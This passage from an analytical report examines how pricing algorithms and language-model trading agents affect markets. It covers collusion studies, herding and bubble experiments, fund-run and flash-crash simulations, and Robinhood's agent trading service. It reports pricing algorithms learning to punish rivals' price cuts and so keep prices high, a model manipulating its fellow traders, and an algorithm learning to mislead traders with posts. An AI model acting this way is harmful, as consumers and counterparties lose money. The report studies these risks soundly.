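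We would expect this pattern if the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better, a station without competitors should have gained too. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, say only that adoption "may have softened competition", and their caution is justified because nobody outside the firms has seen the software at work. The study therefore cannot show whether the software learned to punish price cuts or followed a fixed rule, such as immediately matching the rival's price, though either could make undercutting pointless.

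There is no comparable study of trading. Goldstein explains that the available data do not show which traders use which algorithms, so researchers cannot compare markets before and after traders adopt them. The evidence that trading algorithms collude therefore comes only from simulations.

### Why intent is hard to find

Competition authorities usually look for evidence of an agreement, such as a message between rivals or minutes of a meeting. People rarely keep prices high without an agreement, especially when there are more than two sellers, so the absence of such evidence has been a fair sign of innocence. These experiments produce no such evidence. The operator tells the algorithm to maximise profit, which is lawful, and the punishment exists only as a pattern in thousands of Q-values. In *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (2020), Calvano and colleagues warn that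 this could give firms a way to collude lawfully.

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection has some force as a point about blame. Some economists also use the word narrowly. Calvano and colleagues reserve it for high prices that a system of reward and punishment keeps in place, which would exclude the learning flaw. But the people trading against the speculators lose the same amount of money whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

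An investigator can at least test an algorithm. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program, run it in a copy of the market and force it to cut its price, as the researchers did in their own experiments. If its rival responds by cutting its own price sharply and then gradually raising it, the authority has evidence of punishment, but still no evidence that anyone intended it.

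The same test would detect nothing when the learning flaw is the cause, because those programs trade cautiously and do not punish. An operator could truthfully call this prudence, and an examiner looking at one program alone would have no reason to disagree. Language-model agents also leave written notes to examine, but a note about avoiding a price war is ambiguous, since a firm may lawfully decide on its own not to start one.

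## Experiments with markets of language-model traders

Researchers have let language models trade in small artificial markets to find out whether such traders steady a market or make its swings worse. Because the researchers know the asset's fundamental value, they can measure how far the price moves from it. The price stayed close to fundamental value in some of these markets but rose to almost 16 times that value in others.

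### Do the models follow the crowd?

Herding can mean copying other traders or reacting alike to the same input. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested for copying. They repeated an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the professionals with language models.

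In each round, an asset is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and eight traders act one after another. Each trader sees the price and all earlier trades, and gets a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time. Before receiving the hint, the trader states what it would do if the hint were favourable or unfavourable, so the researchers can tell when the hint makes no difference.

In the simpler version, the price starts at 50 and fully reflects the information in each trade, so one purchase raises it to 70. For a second trader with a bad hint, the hint cancels out the earlier purchase, so the trader should value the asset at 50 and sell. Ignoring one's own hint is never profitable. In another version, the market maker doubts that there is any news and moves the price less. By the paper's formulas, two purchases raise it only to about 58, but a trader who knows there is news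 should value the asset at about 69 even with a bad hint, so following the crowd is profitable.

Hansen and Lee ran four sessions with each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro) and averaged the results. The ranges below cover different versions of the experiment.

| Decision | Language models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Bought on a good hint and sold on a bad one | 61–97% | 46–51% |
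| Did the same thing whatever the hint | 0–9% | About 20% |

When the models did ignore their hints, they went against the earlier trades instead of following them. But they also relied on their hints too much, and missed cases where following others would have been profitable. When Hansen and Lee told them when herding was the best choice, the models herded in some of those cases but remained reluctant. A firm that tunes its agent for profit would probably give it similar guidance, so commercial agents may herd more than untuned ones.

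The hints were colours, and the models did well when green stood for good news and red for bad. In a variation with the colours swapped, very few of their decisions followed the hint, even though the instructions explained the new meaning. Traders who share such a habit could all make the same wrong trade without copying each other.

These models are several generations old, and the markets were calm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has yet tested whether agents herd more when markets are under stress.

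### Bubbles

Traders in the Federal Reserve experiment profit by being right about what the asset is worth, but in many markets traders can also profit by guessing what others will pay. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in such a market. Economists had first tried this market with people in a study published in 2008.

Six agents, each advising a pension fund, forecast the price of a share over 50 periods. The forecasts themselves set the price:

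price now = (average forecast for the next period + 3) ÷ 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 comes from the 5 per cent interest that the funds could earn at a bank. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63 ÷ 1.05 = 60, which is the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. The agents know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula, and they earn points for accurate forecasts. An agent that forecasts 60 while the others push the price to 98 is right about the fundamental value but earns no points, because a forecast that misses the price by 7 or more scores zero.

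Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. The table shows some of the markets in which all six agents used the same model.

| Traders | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 17 | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 20 | 919 |
| o3 | 6 | 6 | 810 |
| People | 6 | 5 | 790 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 6 | 428 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0 | 66 |
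| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0 | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0 | 60 |

The paper reports that the price exceeded fundamental value by as much as 14.9 times that value, so the price peaked at about 15.9 times fundamental value. This peak reflects the rules more than the model, because the software rejected forecasts above 1,000, which made any price above about 955 impossible.

Saxena and colleagues argue that bubbles form only when the models are of middling ability. The weakest models did not project price trends forward strongly enough, and the strongest ones worked out the value of 60 and stayed with it. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles only when its reasoning mode was on, which supports the claim about weak models. The claim about strong models is less secure, since o3 was a strong model for its time and formed a bubble in every run.

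The researchers then put six different models into one market. Only two of them, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B, had formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, but the mixed market formed a bubble in 26 of 50 runs. In six of those runs, the first half was fairly calm. The price could not have risen as high as it did if GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had both kept forecasting 60, so at least one of them must have raised its forecast.

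The researchers placed one strong model among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini-3-Flash began by forecasting 60, then started to predict what the other five would forecast. It earned an average of 536 points a period, against 388 for each of the others. The price took about six periods to peak and another six to fall by half, compared with about seven and nine when all six agents were Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini also gave up on 60, but more slowly, and at first blended the trend with its estimate of the value. It made the price rise more slowly and earned only 320 points. Gemini-3-Flash therefore made the market less stable, but it served its operator better, so the operator would have had no reason to object.

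Some of the stronger models recognised the experiment from their training data, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the price formula, which its instructions had left out. Saxena and colleagues reply that no model knew how high the original bubbles went and none copied the human results exactly. This makes it less likely that the bubbles came from memory, but models that remembered the study may have kept prices steady because they remembered the right answer. The researchers also tested only one mixture of six different models, so the even odds of a bubble apply only to that mixture.

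### Measuring similar decisions

Suppose that 100 agents each trade 100 shares and that, on a day without news, each is as likely to buy as to sell. Purchases and sales then balance on average, but rarely on any one day. The size of a typical imbalance (its standard deviation) depends on how similar the decisions are:

imbalance = shares per agent × √(agents × (1 + (agents − 1) × correlation))

The correlation is 0 if any two agents decide independently and 1 if they always make the same trade.

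| Correlation | Typical imbalance, 100 agents | Typical imbalance, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 shares | 2,000 shares |
| 0.1 | 3,300 shares | 12,800 shares |
| 0.5 | 7,100 shares | 28,300 shares |
| 1 | 10,000 shares | 40,000 shares |

When the agents decide independently, quadrupling their number only doubles the imbalance, because most of their orders cancel out. With a correlation of 0.1 between their decisions, the imbalance almost quadruples. Two agents with that correlation make the same trade 55 per cent of the time instead of 50, which nobody would notice by watching the pair, but the market maker has to absorb more than three times as many shares.

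A high correlation is not always a bad sign. If a share is clearly too cheap, sensible traders will all buy it, and their buying corrects the price. A useful measure has to separate this justified agreement from other kinds of correlation.

### When better models make a market riskier

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 invented situations that differed in price, recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they estimated how its orders responded to the gap between price and fundamental value, and subtracted that response from the orders. They then compared the remaining parts of the orders across all 21 pairs of models.

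The remaining parts were more alike in pairs of more capable models, with capability measured by a general knowledge test and by people's votes on chatbot answers. Whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference. This suggests that using several suppliers, the usual remedy for shared models, may achieve little if everyone buys the best model on offer. Averaging the decisions of many models could remove only about half of the variance left in a single model's orders. The statistical evidence is weaker than it would be with 21 independent pairs, because each model appears in six of the pairs.

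Ross and colleagues next built a market with language-model agents and noise traders, who order at random. The fundamental value began at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90, and each agent received a roughly accurate estimate of it. All the agents in a market used the same model, and the researchers ran each mix of agents and noise traders five times. The more agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the value. With no noise traders, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest error because it placed the smallest orders for a given gap between price and value.

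In another version, every agent read the same eight comments in each round, all saying that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. This time the error grew with the number of agents and, over three runs for each mix, reached five to seven times the error in a market of noise traders alone. When the fundamental value rose, the share was underpriced, but many agents concluded that it was overpriced and sold. All the agents' orders had pushed the price toward the value when the comments were harmless, but with the false comments the proportion fell to 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet.

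More capable models make more similar decisions. This helps when the information they share is right, but when it is wrong, their errors add up instead of cancelling out. A firm that upgrades its model may get a better trader, but as more firms upgrade, the whole market becomes more exposed to a single mistake.

The experiments support parts of this argument better than the argument as a whole. Sonnet's poor result fits the paper's title, but three models with three runs per mix are little evidence for a general rule. The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment measured how easily the agents were misled as well as how alike they were. A better test would give each agent a different false comment. If the price then stayed accurate, it would be clear that the earlier errors came from agents sharing the same false comments.

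Milder risks arose even without false information. Prices became more volatile as the share of language-model traders grew, although the prices were more accurate on average. Agents that started with the same cash and holdings also tended to reach their limits at the same time, whichever model they used. Arbitrageurs may have reached their position limits together in much the same way in May 2010.

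### Similar prompts and social contact

Agents can also trade alike because they have similar instructions. Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* describes a simulated stock market with value investors, trend followers, market makers and contrarians. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, reports that agents with similar prompts made correlated trades in this market, which could affect stability. Firms that start from the same published prompt template might therefore trade alike without knowing it.

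TwinMarket, another simulation in the survey, had up to 1,000 agents that could influence one another's opinions. Optimism spread among them until their buying pushed up prices, which seemed to confirm their optimism. The simulation also reproduced the extreme price moves and clusters of volatile days seen in real markets. Much simpler simulations produce extreme moves too, so the resemblance is weak evidence that real bubbles form this way.

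The spread of opinion in TwinMarket seems to contradict the Federal Reserve's finding that models rarely copy. One difference is that the Federal Reserve's agents saw only other traders' trades, whereas TwinMarket's agents read written opinions. Ren and colleagues report that in another study, *Fin-Bias*, models largely repeated whatever analyst rating appeared in a company report, even a fake one. Language models may be swayed by other traders' arguments even if they rarely copy their trades. Nobody has tested this directly by showing the same agents both.

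If traders are vulnerable to misleading text, others can exploit them. The survey describes a learning algorithm that controlled a language model's posts on a simulated social feed. The algorithm learned to mislead a trader who followed the feed's mood, and raised its own profit by about 50 per cent. The agents are not always misled, however. In a separate test, only 27 per cent of fake financial news items changed a trade.

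### A run on a fund

A bank run can start among careful people, because it makes sense to withdraw money if enough others are about to do so. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper of the European Central Bank, recreated this problem with a mutual fund. Of its 50 investors, 30 can withdraw their money early. An investor who withdraws gets 1, and one who stays gets

2 × strength × (50 − 1.25 × withdrawals) ÷ (50 − withdrawals)

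where strength is a number up to 1 for how well the fund's investments are doing. The 1.25 means that the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to raise $1 in a hurry, a loss that falls on those who stay. At a strength of 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody withdraws, 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 others do. The best choice depends on the other investors whenever strength is between 0.50 and about 0.77.

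Anand and colleagues gave this decision to Q-learning programs and to 30 copies of the language model DeepSeek R1. The programs had 25 training runs of 500,000 rounds each, while the language models had three rounds. The programs always learned to withdraw together if strength was below about 0.56 and to stay together if it was higher. The language models disagreed even though they received identical prompts. Some assumed that the others would see the benefit of staying together, while some expected half of them to leave or prepared for the worst.

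In another version, the fund's strength was the probability that it would pay out at all. The average payoffs were the same as before, and the language models' decisions hardly changed. But the Q-learning programs now withdrew at strengths of up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying was better whatever the others did. The cause was a learning flaw like the one that made the simulated speculators trade too cautiously, except that defaults triggered it rather than runs of bad luck. Although the flaw raised the speculators' joint profits, here it cost the programs money and emptied a sound fund.

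The language models reasoned more alike when they had less exact information. When each received its own slightly inaccurate reading of strength, all 30 reasoned that they should withdraw if the reading was below a certain level. At a strength of 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed, only because their readings differed. Fewer agents withdrew when the prompt didn't mention a fund.

The language models thus avoided needless runs better than the learning programs did, but their behaviour near the tipping point was harder to predict. They each made a single decision without seeing anyone else's, whereas investors in a real run may see others leave before deciding. An interview about the study (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025) lists other open questions, including how trouble spreads between connected funds and whether redemption fees would work equally well on both kinds of agent.

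### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in what the agents can see of one another and in how their decisions turn into a price.

| Experiment | What agents see of the others | What sets the price or payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Every earlier trade | A market maker, after each trade |
| Saxena and colleagues | Past prices | The average forecast |
| Ross and colleagues | Past prices | Purchases minus sales |
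| Anand and colleagues | Nothing | The number of withdrawals |

How the market sets prices probably matters most. In the market that produced bubbles, a forecast comes true if enough agents share it, so an agent has to follow the others to forecast accurately. The Federal Reserve's agents were paid according to what the asset turned out to be worth, and Ross and colleagues gave theirs an estimate of the asset's value in every round. Both designs gave the agents a reason to trade toward that value. Real share trading involves both following other traders and estimating value, since a short-term trader's return depends on what the next buyer will pay and a long-term investor's return depends on the company's earnings.

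The choice of model can matter just as much within a single market, as the gap between peak prices of 60 and 954 shows. But the same model also behaved differently depending on which other traders were in the market. A firm that tested Gemini-3-Flash in a market of its own copies would have found perfect stability but learned nothing about how it trades among trend followers.

Giving agents identical information had opposite effects in two of the experiments. Agents erred together when false comments all pointed one way, but they split over whether to withdraw from the fund, probably because that decision was a close call. Small differences in computation between copies of a model can tip a close call either way, but they cannot outweigh eight comments that all agree. If so, the main concern is news that seems clear but is wrong.

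### From simulated markets to real ones

Whether language models make prices more accurate depends on which traders they replace. In the market that Ross and colleagues built, the models replaced traders who placed orders at random, and almost any informed trader would have made prices more accurate than those traders did. In a real market, the models would replace professionals and older algorithms, and no experiment described here compared the models with either group.

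Other simplifications probably make the artificial markets calmer than real ones. Agents in these four experiments did not borrow to trade and had no loss limits, so a falling price could not force anyone to sell. The experiments therefore leave out the feedback from forced selling behind the losses of August 2007. The agents also received the fundamental value or enough information to estimate it. Buyers in a real crash often lack that information.

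Real markets might be steadier than simulated ones because people can intervene. A firm can switch off an agent that keeps losing money, and outside investors can step in when prices look absurd. Running the same simulation more times would reduce the role of chance in the results, but it would not show which omissions from the simulation matter most, because the simulated market would be no more realistic.

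Researchers could look for herding in real trading records instead. A standard measure, developed by the economists Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny for fund managers, compares the share of traders buying a stock with the share normally expected, then subtracts the difference expected by chance. If 70 of 100 agents buy a stock when 50 would be normal, the difference is 20 percentage points, of which about 4 would be expected by chance. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied this measure to live trading by AI agents. Applying it would require records from many firms at once, but each firm sees only its own.

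## A simulated flash crash with language-model agents

In *SoK*, a review of the security of trading agents, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a small market in which selling could trigger more selling, which was not possible in most of the earlier experiments. A few hundred agents running on the same model turned a sale that the market would otherwise have absorbed into a flash crash, although nobody had attacked them and no program had malfunctioned.

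### What the models do when prices fall

Wang and Saxena first recorded how language models respond to a troubled market. They wrote 108 snapshots that differed in the news, the recent price and whether the agent's own position was losing money. They gave each snapshot to three models three times, collecting 324 answers per model, and stored the answers in a lookup table with nine for each market state. A simulated agent picks one of the nine at random, and the simulation interpolates when the price lies between two recorded states.

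A DeepSeek model sold every time it read the experiment's bad headline, and it also sold when prices fell without any news. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, sold in 77 per cent of its answers after the headline but did not sell because of a falling price alone. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Luna* places the model roughly at the "nano" level of earlier model families, meant for cheap, high-volume work. Its answers may therefore not show how OpenAI's stronger models would behave.

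### How the market works

The simulated market has one asset, worth $100, and runs in one-second steps. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, which pulls the price back toward $100. Every order moves the price, and an order of the same size moves it further after a volatile period. This stands in for market makers who cancel their orders when trading becomes volatile.

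Each language-model agent holds 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds what to do with them. If it decides to sell, it sells them all. Deciding every four minutes is slow for a trading program but realistic for this kind of agent. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several copies of a model debate each trade, and even its fastest configuration took more than 240 seconds per decision.

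The agents take their turns at different moments in the four-minute cycle, so they do not all sell in the same second. If 400 agents sell within one cycle, they unload 120,000 shares, worth about $12 million, at an average of 500 a second. The value traders can buy only a limited number of shares in that time. The simulated market is about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock, and the market for a large company's shares would absorb far more.

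### Two shocks without an attacker

The first shock was an ordinary large sale by someone other than the language-model agents. Without those agents, the price fell 2.6 per cent and recovered as value traders bought. With 300 DeepSeek agents in the market, the same sale set off a flash crash in 94 per cent of runs. With 400, the deepest fall averaged 6.6 per cent.

Each agent's sale lowers the price and makes it more volatile, so the next agents are more likely to sell, and their sales push the price down further. Loss limits cause the same cascade in the earlier theory, but nobody gave these agents a loss limit. Here the cascade comes from the model's own responses to a falling price, which an operator could discover only by testing.

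In the second shock, outside selling lowers the price by 9.2 per cent, close to the size of the 2010 crash, and 400 DeepSeek agents deepen the fall to 17.3 per cent.

Luna agents with the same instructions never turned the large sale into a crash, because they did not react to price alone. A firm choosing between the two models on cost or past returns would have no reason to notice the difference. Ren and colleagues mention a similar result from another simulated market, StockAgent, where changing the underlying model changed how the market behaved.

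Wang and Saxena then changed one setting at a time. The table shows the average deepest fall with no agents and with 400 agents. The agents follow the DeepSeek answers except where three models are mixed.

| Setting | Large sale, no agents | Large sale, 400 agents | Outside crash, no agents | Outside crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2.6% | 6.6% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 120 seconds | 2.6% | 13.6% | 9.2% | 24.6% |
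| Decisions every 60 seconds | 2.6% | 24.2% | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Half the value traders | 5.1% | 18.0% | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice the value traders | 1.3% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Volatility does not add to price impact | 2.6% | 4.3% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Three models mixed | 2.6% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.8% |

Faster decisions made the simulated crash worse. When 400 agents decided every minute, they sold into the fall before value traders had absorbed the previous round of selling, although speed could still help a single agent cope with a crash. Models are getting faster and cheaper, so this risk may grow even if the way they reason doesn't change.

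The small shock became a crash only in a thin market. When there were twice as many value traders, 400 agents added less than one percentage point to the fall after the large sale, but they still nearly doubled the size of the outside crash, from 4.6 to 8.6 per cent.

Language models steadied prices in the market that Ross and colleagues built, but those models had an estimate of the asset's value to trade toward. In the crash experiment, the value traders do the buying, and the language-model agents mainly decide whether to exit.

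### A headline that everyone reads

The third shock is a false headline that reaches all the agents. It crashed the market in 93 per cent of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in every run with 400. The market can crash without falling prices triggering more sales, because each agent sells in response to the news at its next turn. The agents herd without copying one another, and this happened with Luna as well.

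Some of the variations show how much selling it takes to cause a crash. The number of sellers below is the number of agents that read the headline multiplied by the share of DeepSeek answers in favour of selling. The "mixed personalities" are five descriptions of the investor, from a cautious retiree to a day trader, which lowered that share to 67 per cent.

| Variation | Agents | Sellers, about | Runs that crashed |
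|---|---|---|---|
| Headline reaches half the agents | 200 | 100 | 0% |
| Mixed personalities | 200 | 134 | 4% |
| Main version | 200 | 200 | 93% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 400 | 200 | 100% |
| Mixed personalities | 400 | 268 | 100% |

The tipping point in this market is between 134 and 200 sellers within four minutes, or roughly $4 million to $6 million of shares. With fewer sellers, the headline has little effect. A firm that tested its agents in a group of 100 would see no crash and could easily conclude that they were safe.

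### Why the exchange pause did not help

Wang and Saxena added the US exchanges' rule for pausing trading in single stocks to the simulation. It never triggered a pause in the headline runs, or in any of 1,500 runs that replayed four real hoaxes with 200 or 400 agents. With 400 agents, the average fall after the large sale was 6.7 per cent with the rule and 6.6 per cent without it. In the outside crash, however, the rule reduced the fall from 17.3 to 12.9 per cent.

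A likely reason is that the price band is centred on the average price of the past five minutes, so it moves down as the price falls. Suppose a $100 stock drops steadily to $94 over four minutes. By then the average has fallen too, so the bottom of a 5 per cent band is at about $93, and the price never reaches it.

According to the Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Operating Committee, which administers the rule, the 5 per cent band applies to stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, another index of large companies, and to some exchange-traded products. The band for other stocks priced above $3 is 10 per cent. The thinly traded stocks that most resemble the simulated one can therefore fall furthest before trading stops.

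The rule is still defensible, because a band tight enough to catch every 6 per cent fall would also interrupt trading after plenty of genuine news. But the rule responds only to price, and most of the agents may already have sold by the time the price has moved far enough to trigger it.

### Safeguards inside the trading system

Wang and Saxena got much better results from two controls between the model and the market. The first is an automatic freeze. When the price moves abnormally fast, ordinary software blocks new orders from the agent without waiting for the model's output. The second is a set of hard limits on losses and positions. An agent that breaches its loss limit stops trading and keeps its shares.

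Together, these controls removed the crashes that 400 agents had caused or amplified, for all three models. The outside crash returned to 9.2 per cent, its size without any agents. In the replayed hoaxes, the average deepest fall was at most 1.3 per cent, which suggests that the first few agents still sold and the movement they caused then froze the others. In all the variations, the controls kept the fall within 1.1 percentage points of its level in a market without agents.

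The freeze also goes off by mistake a few times in a calm hour, and raising the threshold to avoid this slows the response in a real crash. For an agent that trades every few minutes, a few false stops are probably a nuisance at most. They would matter more to a market maker, whose customers expect a price at all times.

Checking news against a second source stops an agent from selling on a false headline that only one outlet carries. The check does not help with the large sale or the outside crash, since neither involves any news to confirm. It would not help with a true headline either, because several outlets soon report real bad news, and then every agent is free to sell at once.

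Confirming a report is also difficult because news outlets reprint one another and share wire services, so ten reports may go back to a single error. Some of the replayed hoaxes came through channels that looked trustworthy, including a wire service's press release, and Wang and Saxena expect that checking only the source's name would have let all four hoaxes through. They recommend counting independent sources, but nobody has yet shown how a trading agent could do that quickly.

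How well these controls work depends on how many operators adopt them. If 400 agents trade a stock and half of them have a freeze, the other 200 are still enough to crash the market after a headline, judging by the runs with 200 agents. An operator that installs the freeze protects others about as much as itself, but only its own agents stop trading when the freeze triggers by mistake.

### Why stopping is better than selling

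Wang and Saxena also gave the agents a stop-loss rule, which sold their shares at a 3 per cent loss. This had by far the worst results of anything they tried, with the price collapsing by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks.

When agents are required to sell at their limits, each wave of sales pushes more agents past theirs. These sales don't require the four-minute deliberation, so value traders have less time to buy between waves. If the rule instead requires agents to halt, those that reach their limits stop trading and add nothing to the fall, however many there are.

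Unfortunately, an individual operator would normally choose the selling rule, because it is meant to get the money out, while a halt leaves the operator holding shares that are losing value. That choice might well be right if the operator's agent were the only one in the market with a stop-loss.

The simulation's design also favours the halt. The asset is worth $100 throughout, so every fall is an error that value traders eventually correct, and an agent that holds on gets its money back. If the company had really lost half its value, the price ought to fall, and an agent that halted at a 3 per cent loss would lose far more than one that sold. The result is strong evidence against giving hundreds of agents the same automatic selling rule, but weaker evidence about what each agent should do once trading has stopped, which may be a decision for a person.

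In the simulation, the value traders are a separate group that no safeguard switches off. But if language-model agents came to do much of the bargain hunting in a real market, freezing them whenever prices fell fast could do harm, because it would remove buying as well as selling.

### Do the results depend on the set-up?

The most obvious objection is that the agents are too similar. They share the same model, prompt, holding size and decision cycle, which strongly favours a crash. Wang and Saxena tested these assumptions one by one, with mixed results.

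Differences in timing helped most. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13 per cent of runs with 400 agents, but in 97 per cent with 600. Varied timing therefore raised the number of agents at which a crash became likely, but did not remove the risk. This version is probably closer to reality than the main one, because real operators do not coordinate their agents' timing.

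Smaller orders, such as an execution algorithm would send, had a similar effect. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 13 to 17 per cent of headline runs when each agent split its sale in two, and in none when each split it in four. With 400 or more agents, the market still crashed in every run. Varying the size of the agents' holdings did not change the headline result. Most agents then held between about 110 and 560 shares, and the market crashed in every run with 200 or 400 agents.

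Dividing the agents among the three models limited the outside crash to 12.8 per cent instead of 17.3, because the third of the agents that ran on Luna did not sell in response to falling prices. But the headline still crashed the market in 92 per cent of runs with 200 agents, because the three models responded similarly to bad news.

Giving agents different personalities could also cause or deepen a crash. Luna agents with the standard prompt never turned the large sale into a crash. When Wang and Saxena assigned the five personalities, some of the agents became momentum traders, who sell because the price is falling. With 400 Luna agents of mixed personalities, the large sale caused a crash in every run, and the outside crash deepened from 9.2 to 12.7 per cent. One sentence added to the prompt was enough to make a previously indifferent model react to price. Diversity among agents therefore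 helps only if the added agents are less likely to sell when the price falls, and an operator who asks for a momentum strategy makes an agent more likely to do so.

A thin market is easy to crash, so Wang and Saxena also made the market two, five and ten times deeper. The number of agents needed to cause a crash grew in proportion. At ten times the depth, 2,000 agents crashed the market in at most 24 per cent of headline runs, but 3,000 agents, holding $90 million of the same stock, did so in at least 96 per cent. At five times the depth it took 1,500 agents, which the researchers put at about 1 per cent of the agent accounts that the broker Robinhood has reported. That comparison assumes that all 1,500 accounts follow the same model and each hold $30,000 of the same stock, which is a large bet for most small investors.

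### Recorded answers and live ones

In most runs, the agents take their decisions from a lookup table of recorded model answers, but a model might answer differently as a crash unfolds. Wang and Saxena checked this by having Luna decide live for every agent during the ten minutes after the headline, which took 10,003 calls to the model. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in 5 of 5 with 400, the same as with the recorded answers.

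The check supports the headline result, but a live run with DeepSeek would have been a harder test than the one with Luna. Luna does not sell on price alone, so its live decisions were unlikely to change as its own sales pushed the price down. DeepSeek's decisions do depend on the price, and that dependence alone causes the crashes after the large sale.

Nine answers per state is also a small sample. A model that held its shares one time in four would still sell nine times out of nine in about 8 per cent of such samples, so a model that appears always to sell in a given state may sometimes hold. This hardly affects the main result, because the market still crashed in every run when only 67 per cent of 400 agents' answers were to sell. The measured response to falling prices is less reliable, because small errors in it build up from one round of selling to the next.

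### What remains untested

The agents are much simpler than the products that firms would deploy. Each decision is one answer to one prompt, with no search for further news and no memory of earlier trades. An agent that could search might find that the headline was false and wait, or it might equally find that other people were panicking and sell sooner. The experiment also tested only three models, one of them a budget version.

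The simulation omits several parts of a real crash. The agents do not trade with borrowed money, so no lender forces them to sell. There is only one asset, so no arbitrageur can spread the selling to other markets or bring in buyers from them. No fast trader notices the pattern and sells ahead of the agents. Borrowing and front-running would probably deepen the crash, while links to other markets could either deepen or soften it.

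The simulation also leaves out people who could switch off an agent and long-term investors who would buy when the price looked absurdly low. People might not act in time, however, since most of the damage takes place within a few minutes, and a trader at Citigroup took about 15 minutes to notice and cancel a far larger error.

Wang and Saxena accept that their agent counts apply to a thinly traded stock and not to markets in general. They suggest repeating the experiment in ABIDES, a market simulator, after matching it to the order book of one real stock. That would give a more believable number of agents for that stock. Researchers would also have to know how many agents hold the stock, which models they run on and how often they decide to judge how close the real market is to that number.

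## What is known about AI agents already trading

Small investors in the United States can now connect an AI agent to a brokerage account and let it trade with their money. Robinhood, a broker with about 27 million funded customers (Axios, *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card*, 2026), opened such a service on 27 May 2026. Robinhood's figures give a first idea of how many agents are trading, but not of how similar their trades are.

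### Connecting an agent to a brokerage account

The customer chooses an AI product, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, and gives it a link to Robinhood's server. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use external software. The customer then opens a separate account for the agent, puts money in it and gives instructions in plain English. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests instructions such as buying $100 of a share whenever its price drops by 2 per cent or more in a day, or reading news and industry reports and building a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry.

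These two instructions could affect a market in opposite ways. Agents that buy after a fall steady the price. If 10,000 customers gave that instruction for the same share, a 2 per cent drop would trigger $1 million of purchases. But if thousands of agents read the same news in search of little-known companies, they may end up holding the same thinly traded shares. In simulation, a few hundred agents could crash shares of this kind. Robinhood offers both instructions only as examples, so they may not be typical of what customers ask for.

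Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten commands in June 2026. Eight look up information or simulate an order, and the other two place and cancel orders. The simulation returns warnings about a planned trade, but the guide does not require the agent to run it before placing the order.

An agent can read the balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but can trade only in its own account. At first it could trade only shares, but by November Robinhood had added options and cryptocurrencies, according to the comparison website Finder. Customers can also cap the size of each trade, according to 卜's article *睡着觉也能炒股？* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

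| Control | What it limits | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The money the agent can trade with | The customer, by adding funds |
| Trade approval | Orders the customer has not seen | The customer, at any time |
| Cap on each trade | The size of one order | The customer |
| Pause or disconnect | All further trading by the agent | The customer |
| Product rules | Short selling, complex options trades, crypto transfers | Robinhood |

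Only the product rules are hard limits, because the customer can loosen all the others. The ban on short selling affects the whole market, because an agent can sell only shares it already owns. The remaining controls protect each account separately, so they don't stop several hundred customers' agents from all selling the same share, even if each customer has a sensible cap and a small balance.

Approval is also weaker for some customers. Finder reports that Robinhood was still introducing the approval feature for outside agents in November. Customers who don't have it yet can instead tell the agent to ask before trading, but this works only if the agent follows the instruction.

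Robinhood leaves responsibility for AI agents with the customer. In *Put institutional power to work*, it states that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit outside agents, and warns that AI strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". According to 卜, the company compares suggestions from the agents it hosts to those a customer might get from the internet or a friend, and the law on who pays for an agent's losses is unsettled.

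### What the agents have in common

Robinhood (2026) announced a simpler version on 29 September. With Robinhood Agents, customers create an agent inside the app, without connecting an outside product. The agent asks for approval of each trade unless the customer turns that setting off.

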